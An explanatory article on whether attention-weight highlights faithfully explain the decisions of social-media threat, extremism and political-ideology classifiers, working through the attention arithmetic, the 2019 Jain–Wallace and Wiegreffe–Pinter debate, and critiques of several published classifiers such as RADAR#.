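# Attention weights as explanations in social-media threat classifiers

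## How a threat classifier produces highlighted words

A threat classifier is a machine-learning model that labels the text of a social-media post as threat or no threat, or as extremist or not extremist, and sometimes grades the level of threat. Related models label a text's ideological orientation, for example as liberal, conservative or extremist. Many of these models contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weighted average over the positions in the post. The weights in each average, called attention weights, range from 0 to 1 and sum to 1. Developers often display them as shading, so a moderator who opens a flagged post sees its label and some words shaded darker than others. This shading, called the highlight, looks like a reason for the label, and researchers have argued since 2019 over whether it is one.

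Between 2015 and 2018, which Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2021) call the worst days of the jihadist threat in *A Survey on Extremism Analysis Using Natural Language Processing*, the European Union funded several projects on tracking extremism through text. The hope was to find early signs in people's writing and intervene before they turned to violence. What counts as a sign depends on who labels the training data. Torregrosa and colleagues define extremism as an ideological movement contrary to a society's democratic and ethical values, with violence among its possible methods, but they also report that scholars have no agreed definition of extremism or radicalisation and often use the two words interchangeably. Some developers use a proxy instead. *Modelling Cultural and Socio Economic Dimensions of Political Bias in German Tweets* uses party affiliation, with the Greens and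 the AfD as the two ends of a cultural scale, while Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, worked from 839 quotations by terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians. Either way, the model is never given a definition of a threat, and training only adjusts it to reproduce the labels as well as it can.

The people who read the output, such as platform moderators, can usually act on the post or its author. HSToday's *AI and Online Radicalization Intervention Models and Risk Protocols*, an opinion piece, recommends that each alert carry a risk classification and contextual annotations. The responses it lists range from takedown and account suspension to referral to a deradicalization programme, and it would involve intelligence agencies and judicial authorities in high-risk cases. Highlighted words would be a natural annotation for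 such an alert, and could then reach an official who has never seen the classifier and has no way of knowing how the highlighting was produced.

### From post to label in the recurrent design

The older design puts a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. Jain and Wallace (2019) describe it in full in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their best-known critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), ran their own experiments on the same design in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

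The software first splits the post into words and looks up each one in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every word in the vocabulary. Jain and Wallace's vocabulary for one collection of tweets about drug side effects had 8,686 words. At this stage a word's vector doesn't depend on its context, so "pay" has the same vector in a threat as in a complaint about rent.

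A recurrent network then processes the word vectors in order, updating a running vector that carries information forward from earlier words. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has learned gates that control how much of the running vector to keep and how much to overwrite. *Detecting Radical Text over Online Media using Deep Learning* (2019), for example, describes a detector that pairs word vectors with an LSTM. A bidirectional LSTM makes one pass from left to right and another from right to left, then joins the results. The network produces one vector, called the hidden state, for each word position. The hidden state at "pay" therefore contains some information about both "pay" and the words around it.

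Everything so far happens without attention. The attention layer and the output layer do the rest, in four lines of arithmetic:

```
score     s_t = wᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q)      (additive form)
          s_t = h_t · Q / √m              (scaled dot-product form)
weight    α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)
average   h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t
output    ŷ   = σ(θ · h_α)
```

Here h_t is the hidden state at position t and m is its length. Training sets the values of w, W₁, W₂ and θ. Q is the query, a vector that the layer compares with each hidden state. In question answering, the query comes from the question. A post has no accompanying question, so a developer can leave the query out or use one fixed vector learned in training, and the score then depends only on the hidden state. The choice between the two scoring formulas seems to matter little, since Jain and Wallace got generally comparable results from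 both.

The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so every weight is positive and the weights sum to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in the post leaves them unchanged.

Next, the layer multiplies each hidden state by its attention weight and adds up the results. The vectors that attention weights multiply are called value vectors, and in this design they are the hidden states themselves. The sum, h_α, is a single vector that represents the whole post and is the output layer's only input.

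That output layer multiplies h_α by θ to get the logit, a single number that is the model's score for the label. The function σ then converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. A model with three labels, say liberal, conservative and extremist, computes three logits and converts them into probabilities with a separate softmax.

Ordinary training compares the predicted label with the one in the dataset, with no separate target for the attention weights. Back-propagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back through a network, then adjusts the output layer, the attention layer and the LSTM together. A pattern of attention weights persists if it helps to get the labels right, even if a human reader would not recognise it as picking out the threatening part of a post.

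### One post worked through

For example, the attention layer might give the five hidden states of an invented post, "we will make them pay", the scores 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| Word at the position | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| we | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| will | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| make | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| them | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| pay | 2 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 14.83 | 1.00 |

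The averaged vector is then 0.07 times the hidden state at "we", plus 0.07 times the one at "will", and so on up to 0.50 times the one at "pay". Suppose its product with θ is above zero. The probability of a threat is then above one half and, if the developer has set the cut-off there, the classifier labels the post "threat". The display software matches each weight to the word at the same position and colours "pay" darkest, "make" and "them" more lightly, and "we" and "will" hardly at all.

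Once the weights are shown as colours, it is easy to miss that each one is a share of a fixed total, so it depends on the other words in the post. If the author had added a sixth word with a score of 2 and the other scores had stayed the same, the weight on "pay" would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.33. Weights also tend to be smaller in longer texts. An even split over five words gives each word 0.20, so "make" and "them", at 0.18, are slightly below average although the display shades them. The drug tweets in Jain and Wallace's collection average 20 words, where an even split is 0.05. Their film reviews average 179 words, where an even split is under 0.006 and a weight of 0.18 would be far above average.

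Somebody also has to decide how to turn the weights into colours. A designer may scale the shading so that the largest weight in each post always gets the full colour. A post with almost even weights will then also have a dark word, and the reviewer cannot tell it from a post in which one position has half of the total weight.

### The transformer version

Transformers are the family of networks to which BERT, RoBERTa and current large language models belong. They need no recurrent network underneath, since attention itself moves information between positions, and they do it again at every layer. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the whole dispute, describe the general form in terms of queries, keys and values. Each position produces all three from its current hidden state, by way of three learned matrices. The network compares the query of one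 position with the keys of all positions, and the resulting weights multiply the value vectors:

```
weight    α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √m) / Σ_n exp(q_i · k_n / √m)
output    o_i  = Σ_j α_ij v_j
```

Here m is the length of a key. This is the same scaled dot-product formula as before, but the number of queries differs, which affects the display. The recurrent classifier has one query, so it produces a single row with one weight per word. A transformer has a query for each position, so a post of T positions produces T rows of T weights.

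The model computes many sets of attention weights for each text. Each layer contains several heads, which have their own query, key and value matrices and run in parallel before the layer combines their outputs. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its software adds a marker at the start and end of the text, so "we will make them pay" fills seven positions. One head computes 49 weights for this text and the whole model computes 7,056, but a highlight can show only five values, one per word.

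A developer who wants to shade the words of a post has to choose which attention weights to use. A common method takes the last layer, averages its heads and keeps only the opening marker's row, because the output layer usually computes the logits from that marker's final vector. This is reasonable, but the developer could also use another layer or a single head, and the choice can change which word is shaded darkest. If one head gives "pay" a weight of 0.50 and another gives it 0.10, averaging them produces 0.30, a weight that neither head assigned. The markers also receive some of the weight, which the developer must either drop or spread over the real words.

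Heads also differ in which words they link. Bibal and colleagues cite a 2019 study of BERT by Clark and others, which found heads that link verbs to their direct objects, nouns to their determiners, or pronouns to the things they refer to. A display built on a verb-object head might shade "them" in the invented post because it is a grammatical object, whether or not it matters to the threat. Bibal and colleagues count that study among the few that had examined attention as explanation with many heads at once, and they call for more work comparing the one-head and many-head cases. This gap makes it hard to apply the 2019 results to a current classifier, because the best-known experiments concern a single attention layer on an LSTM.

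Some recent designs fall in between. *A Smart Transformer Based Model* (2026) describes an extremism classifier that uses additive attention to condense the post into single global vectors, so the computation needed for attention grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically.

### Other numbers that can shade a word

Developers can shade words using an attribution method instead of attention. An attribution method is any procedure that scores input words by their effect on the output, and several are in common use. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a word's vector changed very slightly. LIME removes random words from many copies of the post and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on those copies. SHAP builds on Shapley values from game theory and averages the change in output when a word is added to different combinations of the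 other words. The simplest method is leave-one-out, a deletion test that removes one word at a time and records how much the output changes.

All of these can look the same on screen as attention shading, but each measures how the output responds to a word. An attention weight is an intermediate quantity that the recurrent classifier computes before it has any logit. The weight may well track the word's effect on the output, but this has to be tested by experiment because it cannot be determined from the formula.

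### Faithful and plausible

A highlight can be good in two separate ways, and much of the confusion about attention comes from treating them as the same. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. Most later work uses this distinction as given by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

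Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. The component will produce convincing text because its training data consists of such text, but nothing ties that text to what the model computed. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. A police analyst looking at a highlighted post is in much the same position as the judge.

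A reviewer therefore cannot check faithfulness by looking at the highlights. Agreeing that "pay", shaded dark, is the threatening word confirms only that the highlight is plausible, meaning that it matches a human reading of the post. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want correct labels excluded, because an explanation should work just as well for a post that the model gets wrong. They add that any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified like any other claim. Some researchers had described attention this way because the weights are part of the model's own computation.

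They also treat a heat map, their term for a highlight, as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others. One can test this claim, for instance by erasing the parts with the highest scores. But it also assumes that the parts contribute independently of one another, an assumption they state without endorsing. The invented post shows why one might doubt it. "Pay" and "make them" are each harmless in most posts. Any menace comes from the combination, which a display that shades each word separately cannot show.

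Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than dismissing highlights as worthless. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so for any method a patient critic will find inputs where the explanation does not match the model's behavior. They think researchers had fallen into collecting such counterexamples, which was unproductive because perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find. A method might be faithful enough for some models, tasks or regions of the input but not others, down to single posts. They leave open how to measure the degree, which is a large gap. Still, the graded view is useful here because a moderation team needs to know how far to trust the shading its own classifier puts on the posts in its queue, not whether attention is faithful in general.

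### What the shading of "pay" would have to mean

A reviewer who sees "we will make them pay" with "pay" shaded darkest will probably conclude that the classifier labelled the post a threat because of that word. Jain and Wallace describe the same temptation with a film review, where the attention weights highlighted "waste" and the model rated the review negative. This inference rests on several assumptions.

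The weight of 0.50 multiplies the hidden state at the fifth position. The display software printed "pay" there because that was the input word, but the inference assumes that the weight belongs to the word itself. The inference also assumes that this hidden state pushed the logit up, towards "threat". The softmax produces only positive numbers, so a large weight looks the same whether the hidden state counts for or against the label.

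If "pay" is the reason for the verdict, removing it should clearly lower the logit, and removing "we" or "them" should have less effect. This is far from certain, because a classifier could rely heavily on "we" and "them" in a post like this. Torregrosa and colleagues report that extremist texts use more first-person and third-person plural pronouns than ordinary texts. The hidden states blend all five words, so the pronouns could influence the logit through them even while the highlight leaves "we" almost white.

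Jain and Wallace turned expectations of this sort into two requirements. Attention weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, and a different set of weights should lead to a different prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the first as a fair test but object to the second. They argue that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another set of weights with the same result would not by itself discredit the one the model computed. On their view, the shading of "pay" could be one of several true accounts of the verdict. The reviewer would still need evidence that it is true for this classifier and for posts like this one.

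## Why developers read attention weights as explanations

The best reason to read attention weights as an explanation is that the classifier actually uses them. In the recurrent design the averaged vector is a sum over positions, so the logit splits into one term per position:

```
logit = θ · h_α = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t)
```

Each attention weight scales its hidden state's entire contribution to the logit. If an engineer set the weight on "pay" to zero and left the other four unchanged, the fifth hidden state would add nothing to the logit, because it has no other route to the output layer. The classifier doesn't use LIME's scores to compute its label.

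However, this argument is incomplete because a highlight shows only α_t, while each term in the sum is α_t multiplied by θ · h_t. If θ · h_t equalled 2 at all five positions, the logit would be 2 and "pay" would supply exactly half of it, as its weight of 0.50 suggests. The more θ · h_t varies between positions, the less a reader can infer about a position's contribution from its weight alone. Dividing the logit into one term per position is also exact only if every layer after the average is linear.

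Attention weights also require no extra computation. The classifier already computes them for every post, so the display software only has to store them, whereas leave-one-out needs an extra run of the classifier for each word and LIME needs one for each altered copy of the post. This advantage is limited because a platform needs explanations only for the posts it flags. *Explainable, Cross-Platform, Multilingual BERT-Based Framework with Continual Learning* (Kumar, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP and LIME for a hate-speech filter intended to run in real time.

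Part of the appeal comes from machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2015) introduced additive attention, which computes a new set of weights over the source sentence for each word the model produces. If the model is translating "black cat" into French and puts most of the weight on "black" when it produces "noir", the weights look like a word alignment, a pairing of source and translated words that a bilingual reader can check. But a threat classifier produces a single label, and no dictionary pairs the label "threat" with particular words in a post. The nearest substitute is a rationale, the words that a human annotator marks as the reason for a label, but agreement with a rationale shows only that the weights offer a plausible explanation.

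The weights often fall on words that an analyst would have picked, which supporters fairly take as evidence that the weights mean something. Because the weights sum to one, any weight on "the" leaves less for the other positions. So if training has concentrated the weight on an insult, the hidden state at that position probably helped the model get the labels right. This inference is reasonable, though Jain and Wallace objected in 2019 that very different weights can often produce the same prediction.

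Developers have often claimed more than this argument supports. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026), which puts a similar attention layer on a bidirectional LSTM, claims only that tokens with higher weights contribute more to the final representation. That is close to what the formula guarantees. *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) goes further and treats the weight as a measure of how much each word contributes to the classification result. *To Target or Not to Target* (2020), on abusive tweets, likewise equates a higher weight with a larger contribution to the prediction. These two claims leave out the output layer, which turns the representation into a result, and the omission is easy to miss.

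Developers also use attention weights to list the important words for a whole class. *To Target or Not to Target* averages each word's weight within each of four classes, and so counts the euphemism "freaking" as important for classifying tweets as normal. Because some articles are too long to score in full, *A New Korean Text Classification Benchmark for Recognizing the Political Intents* (2023) selects common sentences that contain the most frequent words, then lists the words with high attention scores in those sentences. "Impeachment" and "incompetence" appear together for one class. Words outside the selected sentences could not be listed, however much they affected the classifier.

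### What RADAR# displays

Interpretability has become a selling point for threat classifiers. *Deepthreatexplainer* (Nazarova, Malik et al., 2024) presents its detector partly as a response to earlier work on threatening comments in low-resource languages, which had not studied interpretability. *RADAR#* (Al-Shawakfa, Alsobeh et al., 2025) offers attention highlights for interpretability.

Their classifier labels Arabic tweets as extremist or non-extremist, and they evaluated it on 89,816 tweets from 2011 to 2021. It combines two models. The first passes a tweet through a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of words, then through a bidirectional LSTM and a custom additive attention layer. The second is AraBERT, a BERT model pre-trained on Arabic. Each model computes the probability that the tweet is extremist, and the final probability is 0.4 times the first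 plus 0.6 times the second. The abstract reports 98% accuracy, while the detailed results give 96.1%.

Al-Shawakfa and colleagues work through a tweet that calls on everyone to wage jihad against infidels and apostates and to spread the caliphate. Preprocessing reduces the tweet to nine word stems. The stem for "infidels" has an attention weight of 0.31, "apostates" 0.28, "caliphate" 0.22 and "jihad" 0.15. The other five stems share the remaining 0.04. An analyst would probably have marked the same four words.

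All of these weights come from the first model. AraBERT has 12 layers of 12 heads and splits the tweet into its own subword pieces, but the example gives only its output, 0.94, and none of its attention weights. The first model's output is 0.89, so the final probability is 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.92.

The displayed weights cannot explain AraBERT's share of that result, and AraBERT's share was enough to decide the label. It comes to 0.56, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so RADAR# would have labelled the tweet extremist even if the first model had given it a probability of zero. In general, when AraBERT's probability is above 0.83 or below 0.17, the model behind the highlight cannot change the label. A reviewer could see well-chosen words shaded dark on a tweet whose label did not depend on the shaded model at all. (Elsewhere the paper gives weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and refers to two transformers,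 apparently a leftover from a version with a third model. The first model would have had less than half of the total there too.)

A defender of the highlight could cite the ablation study, in which Al-Shawakfa and colleagues removed one component at a time. The full system had an F1 of 0.97. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed posts.) The F1 fell to 0.96 without AraBERT and to 0.94 without the attention layer. The first model therefore seems to classify nearly as well without AraBERT, and the two models presumably agree on most tweets, but they can agree on a label while relying on different words. The drop to 0.94 suggests that the attention layer helps the classifier, which is a weaker claim than that each weight identifies a reason for a verdict.

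Al-Shawakfa and colleagues also do not explain how they assigned weights to individual words. Their CNN combines neighbouring words, and a pooling step then keeps only the strongest responses, so the LSTM receives fewer positions than the tweet has words. A weight on one of these positions therefore does not correspond directly to a single word. Their main attention figure does not identify the layer the weights come from. The discussion of that figure also gives a weight of 0.04 for the Arabic word for "in", which their preprocessing is meant to delete.

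The same discussion presents a tweet with the phrase "ISIS claims responsibility for the terrorist attack". The weights are 0.28 on "terrorist", 0.22 on "attack" and 0.18 on "ISIS", and Al-Shawakfa and colleagues take this as evidence that the model correctly focuses on extremist content. Yet the phrase reads like a news headline, and an ISIS supporter would be unlikely to call the attack terrorist. The highlighted words fit the topic of terrorism but don't distinguish a report about extremists from a post by an extremist, which is the distinction a moderator needs.

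In the most useful example from Al-Shawakfa and colleagues, RADAR# wrongly flagged a tweet that used "jihad" in its non-violent, spiritual sense. They conclude from the attention weights that the model had given the word too much importance. A reviewer who saw the word highlighted might well overrule the flag, which is helpful if they are right. They could have checked this conclusion by deleting "jihad" and running the classifier again. They report a processing time of 18 milliseconds per tweet and an average of 17.1 words after preprocessing, so even a full leave-one-out test would take about a third of a second per tweet. They report no deletion test and leave LIME and SHAP to future work.

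### Three sets of weights and no highlight

In *A Smart Transformer-Based Model to Classify Extremist Behavior on Social Media*, Salah, El-Bakry and Rezk (2026) similarly describe their additive attention as able to prioritize the words most relevant to extremism. The formulas don't refer to extremism, so the model would have to learn any such priority in training, and the paper includes no weights that would show whether it did.

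Highlighting words would also be difficult with this model, because it computes three sets of attention weights for each tweet. The first set averages the query vectors into one global query. The second depends on that global query and averages the keys into a global key, and the third depends on the global key and averages the value vectors. The model then joins all three averages and passes them towards the output layer. A word could have a weight of 0.40 in one set and 0.05 in another, so a developer who wanted to shade it would have to choose between the weights or combine them somehow.

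The accuracy results only weakly support the idea that attention found the right words. The model's F1 is 0.916, against 0.909 for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a much older kind of classifier that adds up weighted features. The gap in accuracy is half a percentage point, or about 17 tweets in a test set of roughly 3,480. Salah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. They also ran no ablation to separate the effect of attention from that of the linguistic features they extracted by other means.

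A linear SVM has one coefficient for each feature, and its sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score. If the features are words, a reviewer can read the explanation directly from the coefficients. For a developer who cares about explanation, a gain of 0.007 in F1 over the SVM seems too small to justify giving that up.

### Highlights in ideology classifiers

Researchers also display attention in classifiers of political ideology. In *Multi-view Models for Political Ideology Detection of News Articles*, Kulkarni, Skiena and colleagues (2018) use it to inspect which sentences or words are most predictive. In *A Weakly-Supervised Attention-based Visualization Tool for Assessing Political Affiliation*, Rajamohan, Romanella and Ramesh (2019) shade words in Twitter users' profile descriptions and interpret darker boxes as larger contributions to the classification. In *POLITICS*,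 Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use attention to compare a language model they pre-trained on political news with a more conventional one.

| | Texts and labels | Weights displayed | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 120,000 news articles; left, centre or right | One per sentence, in two articles | Gun control, feminists and transgender people in one article; God and religion in the other |
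| Rajamohan and colleagues | 127,191 profile descriptions; liberal or conservative | One per word, in sample profiles | Hashtags, and some words they had not expected |
| Liu and colleagues | News articles; left, right or not hyperpartisan | The opening marker's row in the last layer, combined over all heads | "Ashley Judd", "worst" and "Trump" in one article |

The display by Kulkarni and colleagues has the same weakness as the one for RADAR#, since it covers only part of the model. Their classifier also processes the article's headline and hyperlinks, through separate components. Adding the hyperlinks to the headline and text raised its F1 from about 0.70 to 0.80, so the links clearly matter to its predictions, but shading the sentences cannot show their effect. The sentences look convincing partly because they match what people already associate with left and right. The article containing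 "God" describes a Catholic prayer exercise. Its label comes from its outlet's rating, so it would count as right-wing whether or not the text takes a political position.

Rajamohan and colleagues varied the size of the vocabulary and found that this changed how interpretable the attention highlights were but hardly changed classification performance. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, more of each profile became placeholders for unknown words, and some of the attention weight went to these placeholders, which no reader could interpret. They used unexpected words in the highlights as a sign that they needed to clean the text more thoroughly. They also timed a domain expert looking for wrong labels, but the expert worked from two-dimensional maps of the profiles, so the timings are no evidence about the highlights.

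Liu and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They drew 20 test articles at random, which guards against showing only the flattering cases, and compared their model's attention with that of a baseline trained on the same news articles. In 13 of the 20, their model's attention picked out salient people, events and expressions of sentiment that the baseline's missed. Their model was also the better classifier on this task, with an F1 of 0.70 against 0.61. One would expect better predictions to come with more sensible highlights if attention reflected the reasons for the predictions.

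The weights on "Trump" and "worst" may instead come from pre-training, in which case they would appear whatever label the model assigned. During pre-training, Liu and colleagues hid names and sentiment words more often than other words and trained the model to fill them in, while the baseline had to fill in words hidden at random. Liu and colleagues themselves credit their pre-training methods for the difference in attention. A deletion test could have helped to separate the two explanations, but their main experiments do not include one.

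### How developers checked the weights

The papers on these five classifiers, two for extremism and three for ideology, report no test of whether the attention weights were faithful. Where the developers displayed weights, they judged them by whether the prominent words made sense, which is a test of plausibility. Five papers are too few to show how common this practice is, but they show that it continued after the objections of 2019, since RADAR# appeared in 2025 and the model by Salah and colleagues in August 2026.

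*Interpretable Multi-Modal Hate Speech Detection* (2021), from the neighbouring field of hate speech, comes closer to a test by comparing attention scores with a perturbation-based method, which changes the input and measures how the output responds. The paper describes the results as "strikingly similar", so it shows only the attention scores. Its examples include tweets with coded slurs such as "skypes" and "yahoos", which a moderator might not recognise without help. Comparing attention with perturbation is the right kind of check, and a close match would be good evidence for that particular model. But readers cannot judge how close the match was from the phrase "strikingly similar" and one set of results.

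Developers can also make a highlight more plausible without making it more faithful. *Detecting mental disorder on social media* (2024) describes a classifier whose explanation is a list of words with their attention weights. Before the softmax, a mask keeps the model from giving weight to words that are irrelevant "from the perspective of explanation". The mask is part of the model's computation, so the listed weights are the ones the model uses. However, the model applies those weights to vectors from BERTweet, a transformer trained on tweets, which has already mixed information from the masked words into the vectors of their neighbours. A masked word can therefore affect the verdict even though the mask keeps it out of the explanation.

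## The case that attention does not explain, and the reply that it depends on the model

The tests these developers left out already existed. In 2019 Jain and Wallace trained attention classifiers on several collections of text and checked whether the weights behaved as a reader of a highlight would expect. None of the classifiers was trained to detect threats, but one had a fairly similar task, sorting tweets by whether they mention a bad reaction to a drug. Such tweets are rare, as threats are, and made up about 12% of the test set. This classifier was also the weakest of the seven that worked on single texts, with an F1 of 0.61. The other six labelled short and long film reviews as positive or negative, newsgroup posts as hockey or baseball, news articles as world or business, and hospital discharge summaries by diagnosis (diabetes or not in one collection, acute or chronic anemia in another).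 Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Most of their results concern a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer. For comparison, they replaced the LSTM with a layer that transforms each word's vector separately. In this no-context model, the hidden state at "pay" holds no information about the rest of the post.

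### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

To test whether attention agrees with other measures of importance, Jain and Wallace compared its ranking of the words in each text with the rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's τ:

```
τ = (word pairs in the same order − word pairs in opposite order) / all word pairs
```

τ is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.45 means the two measures put about 73% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The table gives the average τ for each of the two labels.

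| Texts | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, no-context model | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tweets | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| Short film reviews | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Long film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| News articles | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes summaries | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
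| Anemia summaries | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

With the LSTM, attention agrees with the other measures, but only loosely. Its agreement with gradients is slightly closer for the drug tweets than for most collections, though it varies a lot from tweet to tweet (the standard deviation is about 0.17). Without the LSTM the agreement is much closer, so the attention layer alone can't be the main problem. Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem arises before the attention layer, when the LSTM mixes information from all the words into every hidden state.

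A low τ could also be an artefact, because the measure counts every pair of words, including the many pairs in a long text, such as "the" and "of", whose order doesn't matter. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, however, the agreement between those two was more than 0.2 higher than the agreement of either with attention. This is a good answer to the general worry, but it doesn't settle the question for highlights. A reviewer looks mostly at the two or three darkest words, and attention might pick the right ones while ordering the rest badly. Jain and Wallace admit that they did not rule this out.

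They also do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about the model. They held the attention weights fixed when calculating gradients, which leaves out any effect a word has by shifting those weights. Leave-one-out reruns the whole classifier, so it includes that effect, and its results were similar. They say it is subjective how high τ would have to be before anyone should trust a highlight.

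Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this test, so the disagreement between the two papers is narrower than their titles suggest. It is about what happens when someone changes the attention weights.

### Shuffled weights and the uniform baseline

Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights randomly across its positions, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded how far the predicted probability moved. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change. In the film review where attention had highlighted "waste", the classifier gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006. The prediction also barely changed for many other texts, including some in which a single position had held a large share of the weight. A highlight on such a text would suggest that a few words decided the label, yet the classifier gives almost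 the same output with the weights in random places.

The output layer helps explain this, because the logit is a weighted average of the numbers θ · h_t, one for each position. Suppose that in "we will make them pay" all five numbers lie between 1.95 and 2.05. Then the logit must too, whatever the weights, and the probability of a threat stays between 0.875 and 0.886. Something like this seems to happen in real classifiers. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), cited by Bibal and colleagues, concluded that attention fails as a faithful explanation partly because all input words have roughly the same influence on the prediction.

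Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by asking whether these classifiers needed attention at all. They trained a second version of each one, identical except that it gave every position the same weight. If learned attention contributed much to performance, this uniform baseline should have scored clearly lower. F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts, and from 0.831 to 0.822 on short film reviews. It fell more on long film reviews (0.902 to 0.879), anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

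They concluded that the two news collections were poor test cases, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped them from their later experiments. This removed the newsgroup posts, which had by far the lowest correlations in the table above. But the correlations for the news articles were ordinary, so dropping both collections does not solve the general problem of weak correlations.

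This is a fair point about research design, since shuffling weights that a classifier never needed reveals little about attention in classifiers that do need it. It is less reassuring for a moderation team. A classifier that would do just as well with even weights still computes uneven ones, and the display software still turns them into shading, so the reviewer sees the same sort of highlight whether or not the classifier needs attention. If a threat classifier does just as well with even weights, its developers have little reason to rely on its highlights, whatever may be true of attention in other models.

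The criticism covers the drug tweets, the collection most like a moderation queue, but Wiegreffe and Pinter left them out of their reply because some of the original tweets were no longer available. The short film reviews average 19 words, about the length of a tweet, and their loss of 0.009 suggests that attention may contribute little in texts that short. However, RADAR# did somewhat worse without its attention layer, although removing a layer changes a model more than evening out the layer's weights does.

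### The search for a very different highlight

Shuffling is a blunt method, and Jain and Wallace went on to search for weights that differed from the original ones as much as possible while leaving the prediction almost where it was. They needed a measure of how different two sets of weights are, and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

```
JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ_t α_t ln(α_t / m_t) + ½ Σ_t β_t ln(β_t / m_t)
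            where m_t = (α_t + β_t) / 2

search:     choose β to make JSD(α, β) as large as possible
            while the probability moves by no more than 0.01
```

The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no position has weight in both. In the invented post, moving all the weight to "we" gives a JSD of roughly 0.57 from the original weights. If θ · h_t is as even across positions as in the example above, the prediction barely changes.

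For many texts in Jain and Wallace's collections, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the original ones. In the film review, the new weights shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the classifier still gave the review a 0.01 chance of being positive. For one of the drug tweets, new weights changed the probability by 0.002. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, and that a display showing "waste" as the reason is therefore misleading.

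Confident predictions make the search easier. A logit of 7 corresponds to a probability of 0.999 and a logit of 5 to 0.993, so the search can lower the logit by two points and stay within the limit of 0.01. The same cut would take a logit of 1 to −1 and reverse the label. An unchanged probability is therefore weaker evidence when the classifier is sure about a post than when the post is borderline, and reporting the results in logits as well would have been useful.

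The diabetes classifier was the main exception. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search could not move far from the original weights without changing it too. Otherwise, the weights were as easy to replace as elsewhere. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that indicate diabetes very reliably, so moving the weights off those words removes the evidence. They saw similar reliable words in the drug tweets, where attention agreed better with the other measures on tweets that reported a reaction. A threat classifier might behave in the same way on posts with an explicit phrase such as "kill you". On posts like "we will make them pay", which have no single decisive word, changing the weights would probably affect the prediction less.

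### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the search on two grounds. The first is that it separates the attention weights from the layer that produces them. Training fitted that layer to the layers around it, but Jain and Wallace adjusted the weights freely and separately for each text. For a film review of average length, the search could adjust 179 weights to keep one output the same, so its success is unsurprising. The trained classifier has no such freedom because it always computes the same weights for the same review. Jain and Wallace themselves acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substitute weights.

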